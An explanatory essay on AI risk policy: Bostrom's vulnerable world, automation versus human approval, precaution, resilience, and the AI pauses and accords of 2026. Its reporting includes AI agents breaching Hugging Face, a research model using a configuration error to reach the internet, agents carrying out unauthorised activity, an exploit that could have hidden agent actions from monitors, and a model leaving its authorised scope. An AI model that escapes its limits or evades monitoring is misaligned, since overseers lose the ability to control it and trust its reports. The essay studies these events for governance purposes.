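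Variety among suppliers is hard to achieve because different products can contain the same component. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a security flaw in Brotli, a tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on systems that rely on Node.js, Bun or Envoy, three web software tools. A company that bought from several suppliers to spread its risk might have had Brotli in every product. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

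Depending on a new technology more slowly means keeping the old method working until the new one has proved reliable. The Collingridge dilemma makes this awkward, because the old method is easiest to keep while people still know little about the harm the new one could do.

Someone who thinks tools are neutral would rely first on liability and criminal law, which don't restrict the tool itself. But they can also consistently support limits on who can buy it. For example, ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser that bombers have used as an explosive, and the European Union bans shops from selling concentrated forms of it to the general public, though farmers can still buy it.

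People who regard autonomous systems as a distinct danger want to limit what companies build, for example by capping the size of training runs or requiring a waiting period between models. They also want to limit how freely a finished system can act, for example by cutting it off from the internet. Both sides can support this second kind of limit. A properly sealed test network would have stopped the Hugging Face breach, whether one blames OpenAI's engineers or its agents. Limits on building are more controversial because they seem pointless to anyone who thinks the systems are only tools. However, there is also an argument for strict limits that assumes only tools and the people who use them.

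### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but Bostrom suspects that this is luck, and a ball cannot be put back once it is drawn.

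Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, a set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless society first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

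Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes", an imagined world in which anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with household materials. A real nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and this has kept such weapons in the hands of a few states. Physicists did not choose this difficulty, and in the early 1930s nobody knew that bombs would be so hard to make.

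Bostrom argues that for any action, however self-defeating, "there is some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action". Suppose the fraction is one in a million, or 8,000 of 8 billion people. If the police had a 99.9% chance of stopping each of them, about eight would still succeed, and the chance of stopping all 8,000 would be about 1 in 3,000 (0.999^8,000). If each success destroyed a city, the damage would fall short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but if the easily made weapon were a contagious virus, one success might be enough to reach it.

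The easy bomb is a tool in the strictest sense, and Joseph Pitt could consistently say that it holds no values. But the remedies usually favored by people who believe tools are neutral would fail against it. Punishment does not deter somebody who is willing to die, and no bomber could pay for the damage. The remaining options are to control the materials and the knowledge, to watch everyone closely enough to intervene in time, or to avoid inventing the bomb. Someone who believes tools are neutral could therefore support stricter controls than many people who worry about autonomous AI.

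Bostrom describes an extreme version of the second option, in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI systems screen the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He says a vulnerable world might require this, but he doesn't recommend it for the present world. A government with such powers could become a tyranny that nobody could remove, which would also be a catastrophe. He treats the hypothesis that the world is vulnerable as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument therefore gives a reason to watch for inventions that put mass destruction within many people's reach, but justifying surveillance of everyone now would take much more.

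### Where the measures conflict

Automation prevents some operator errors but leaves more decisions to machines, while requiring human approval does the reverse. Aviation accidents show the risks of both. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. An automatic warning system instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller, working alone, told the first crew to descend. They obeyed him, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots should follow the automatic system when it disagrees with a controller. In the 737 MAX crashes, by contrast, the pilots were right to resist the software. A general rule that a person should always make the final decision would therefore have prevented that kind of accident but caused the kind that happened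 at Überlingen.

One compromise is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day and its supervisor has an hour to review them, or 3.6 seconds each. If only 20 of the actions are hard to undo, the supervisor has three minutes for each of those. But somebody has to decide in advance which actions count as hard to undo. In version C of the power grid example, a change to the filter on the fault log would have looked easy to reverse, so it would not have needed approval, and the worn equipment would still have failed.

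Limits on autonomy can require more automation. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it checks.

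Using AI models to monitor AI systems seems unavoidable, because people could not read so much material. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. But a monitor capable enough to investigate a system may share that system's faults. A detector that can only raise an alarm is closer to a simple device such as a thermostat. It makes sense to leave the power to shut systems down with simple devices and, where time allows, with people.

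Having a variety of suppliers also conflicts with limiting access. Suppose each company with a dangerous model has a 2% chance a year of losing it to thieves. With three such companies, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%. With thirty, it is about 45%. Having fewer companies would reduce the risk of misuse, but most of the economy would then depend on three models, and a flaw in one could disable a third of that activity at once. An access rule could reduce the conflict by letting many companies sell ordinary AI services and only a few handle the most dangerous abilities, provided that developers can separate the two.

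### A choice between two measures

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government can afford only one of two measures, which cost the same. The first, a programme of fallbacks, reduces the chance of a catastrophe over some period by 0.5 percentage points. The second restricts how freely AI systems act. This restriction reduces the chance by 1.5 points if autonomous systems are a distinct danger. Whether or not they are, it also adds 0.2 points, because people take over work that machines were doing and make mistakes.

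Let q be the government's credence in the distinct risk, meaning the probability it assigns to the danger being real. The expected benefit of the restriction, in percentage points, is then

1.5q − 0.2

This is above zero when q is more than about 0.13 (0.2 ÷ 1.5), and above the 0.5 points from fallbacks when q is more than about 0.47 (0.7 ÷ 1.5).

| Credence in the distinct risk | Benefit of fallbacks | Benefit of restriction |
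|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0.13 | 0.5 | About 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.47 | 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A person who thinks the distinct risk is probably not real can still have reason to restrict autonomy. At a credence of 0.3, the restriction is better than doing nothing, and a government that can afford both measures might want both. If it has to choose one, it should prefer fallbacks. Much of the public argument is between people who seem to be near the two ends of the table, where the choice is easy. In the middle, the choice depends at least as much on the other numbers as on the credence.

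The choice depends most on how much of the danger the restriction removes. If rivals abroad ignore it, so that it removes only half as much, its benefit becomes 0.75q − 0.2, and it beats fallbacks only if q is above about 0.93. Someone who is fairly sure that autonomous systems are dangerous could then sensibly spend the money on fallbacks. International agreement would do more to change that choice than further argument about whether the danger is real.

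The fallback figure is also uncertain. Fallbacks could do more than 0.5 points of good if they also helped society survive an attack by autonomous systems, or almost none if such systems disabled the fallbacks first.

### Precaution and its own risks

The precautionary principle is a way to make decisions when nobody trusts the estimates of risk. Its weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people would dispute this, since they insure their houses without being certain of a fire. The strong form forbids an activity until whoever wants to go ahead with it has shown that it is safe. OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts is a small example, because the activity has to stop unless staff can establish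 that the alarm is false.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions, because precautions carry risks too. A regulator who holds back a new drug protects patients from unknown side effects, but some will die of the disease while they wait. The strong principle then forbids both approval and delay. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice one risk and overlook the other.

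Japan shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices then led people to use less heating, which caused at least 1,280 more deaths by 2014. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident. This comparison leaves out any accidents the shutdown prevented, which nobody can count, but it shows that a precaution can kill people without attracting much notice.

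Sunstein's objection clearly applies to AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If AI led to a cure for all cancers, and a pause delayed that cure by six weeks, more than a million more people would die. The forecast may be far too hopeful, and delaying one model by six weeks would not necessarily delay a cure by six weeks, since clinical trials take years. But anyone who takes distant AI catastrophes seriously can hardly dismiss possible cures for being distant.

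The best reply relies on irreversibility. A delayed cure still arrives, and society can still decide to go faster, but nobody gets another chance to choose after an unrecoverable collapse. Sunstein accepts part of this. He has proposed narrower principles for catastrophic and irreversible harms, under which keeping an option open while people learn more can justify some sacrifice. He also points out that delay causes irreversible harm too, because patients die waiting for the cure.

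Irreversibility is therefore a reason to give some harms more weight. In the worked choice, suppose that the distinct risk would bring an unrecoverable catastrophe, that the other harms would be recoverable, and that the government gives each point of unrecoverable harm twice the weight of a point of recoverable harm. The restriction then beats fallbacks when q is above about 0.23 (0.7 ÷ 3), instead of 0.47. If the government gives unrecoverable harm three times the weight, the threshold falls to about 0.16.

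In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested that it makes sense to go further and simply avoid the worst outcome when people have no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is realistic and unacceptable, and they have little to gain from taking the chance. AI policies differ on the last condition. A delay of a few months could meet it, because the delay gives up little compared with what society would lose in a catastrophe. A permanent ban on advanced AI would give up every benefit that Amodei hopes for, so it meets the condition only if those benefits are much smaller than he believes or are available in some safer way.

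### Resilience or drastic limits

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should rely mainly on resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They also want policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a major aim. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control. They think such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be like earlier technologies.

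They mainly argue against nonproliferation, in which governments allow only a few approved organisations to build the most capable systems. They think it is hard to enforce because building a given system keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would create single points of failure, since many products would depend on a few models, and would concentrate power in the approved companies. The critics make the same case against entrenchment, but here it is directed at people who want limits on AI.

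The worked example supports their interest in reducing uncertainty. Suppose the government's credence in the distinct risk is 0.4, so it would choose fallbacks and gain 0.5 points. If research could first settle whether the risk was real, the government would choose the restriction if it was (a gain of 1.3) and fallbacks if it wasn't (a gain of 0.5). The expected gain would then be 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.82 points, so the research would be worth up to 0.32 points, more than half the gain from fallbacks alone. But the research would be worth much less if the answer came only after years, or from the catastrophe itself.

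Their argument here depends on the effects of AI spreading over decades, which they expect because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think the benefits and risks arise mainly when people put AI to use, and much less while companies develop it. The incidents of 2026 count against this second claim. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran a model that OpenAI had never released, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks gave no protection.

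However, those incidents did no lasting harm on a large scale, and the organisations involved repaired their systems and published what they had learned. Resilience worked for harms of that size, but it may not work for harms that would leave nobody able to recover. A society can't practise recovering from such harms, and past recoveries from smaller ones provide little evidence about them.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that drastic limits may also be hard to reverse. A licensing system could gain the momentum that Hughes saw in large technologies, because the approved companies would have a strong reason to defend it after the danger had passed. This favours limits that expire unless a government justifies them again, but it doesn't show that all limits are unwise.

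### Pauses and policies in 2026

Companies tried several short pauses in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and had used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones. That month, Anthropic reported that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

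In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models and told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Straits Times, the agents found previously unknown flaws, and training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research reported finding an exploit that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

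OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This measure follows most directly from the distinct-risk view, because the company held the model back over the model's own behaviour, without waiting for a customer to misuse it.

Amodei's September essay called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing development enough for safety work to keep up, without halting it. He wanted this because AI was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because he feared that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently enough for researchers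 to learn much from them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as agreeing that the frontier needs pacing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, give outside evaluators access like an employee's, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and meet safety thresholds before going further. He accepts that a distinct risk exists, since the danger he describes includes losing control of a model. He also argues, in line with the amplification view, that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and he believes careful builders can make the distinct risk very small.

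Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out in time. This gap is serious because systems may behave differently in tests. Both think liability should remain but is not enough by itself.

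Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access since mid-October, though Mowshowitz doubts that evaluators are getting all the access that phrase implies.

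| Measure | Length or deadline | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps with research | 14 days | Anthropic |
| White House accord, external auditor | 31 December 2026 | No agency |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | The government, if Congress passes a law |

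These periods are short even for AI. If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in 14 days, 27% in six weeks and 67% in 90 days. Other work continues during a wait, so the actual slowdown would be smaller. Still, Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His view has some support, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all delayed work without a law or agreement requiring it, so competition does not make restraint impossible. But a company can wait alone without falling behind only while it has a lead, and these delays don't show what would happen once that lead was gone.

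President Trump has opposed broad federal legislation and favours what he calls "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results.

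Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it, and does not specify what the auditors must test. Still, its first promise includes preventing models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, the danger that the distinct-risk view emphasises. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that the text also allows that turning the promises into law may later make sense.

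The administration's other measures fit the view that people should answer for what their tools do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies, and a new federal task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to them. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the task force has 120 days from early October to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The FTC's chairman has warned that companies might use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. The warning is reasonable, since Amodei's company had listed its shares on the stock market less than two weeks before he published his proposals, but a company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

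On 3 December the task force met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed on dates with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies will set up their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of December, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January.

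Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want much stricter limits. Their bill would ban AI too powerful for people to control, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Unlike a waiting period, a ban would need a workable test of which systems are too powerful, and the systems hardest to control might appear the most obedient when tested. Punto Informatico says a law on AI development may have a better chance in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a majority, but Trump could veto it.
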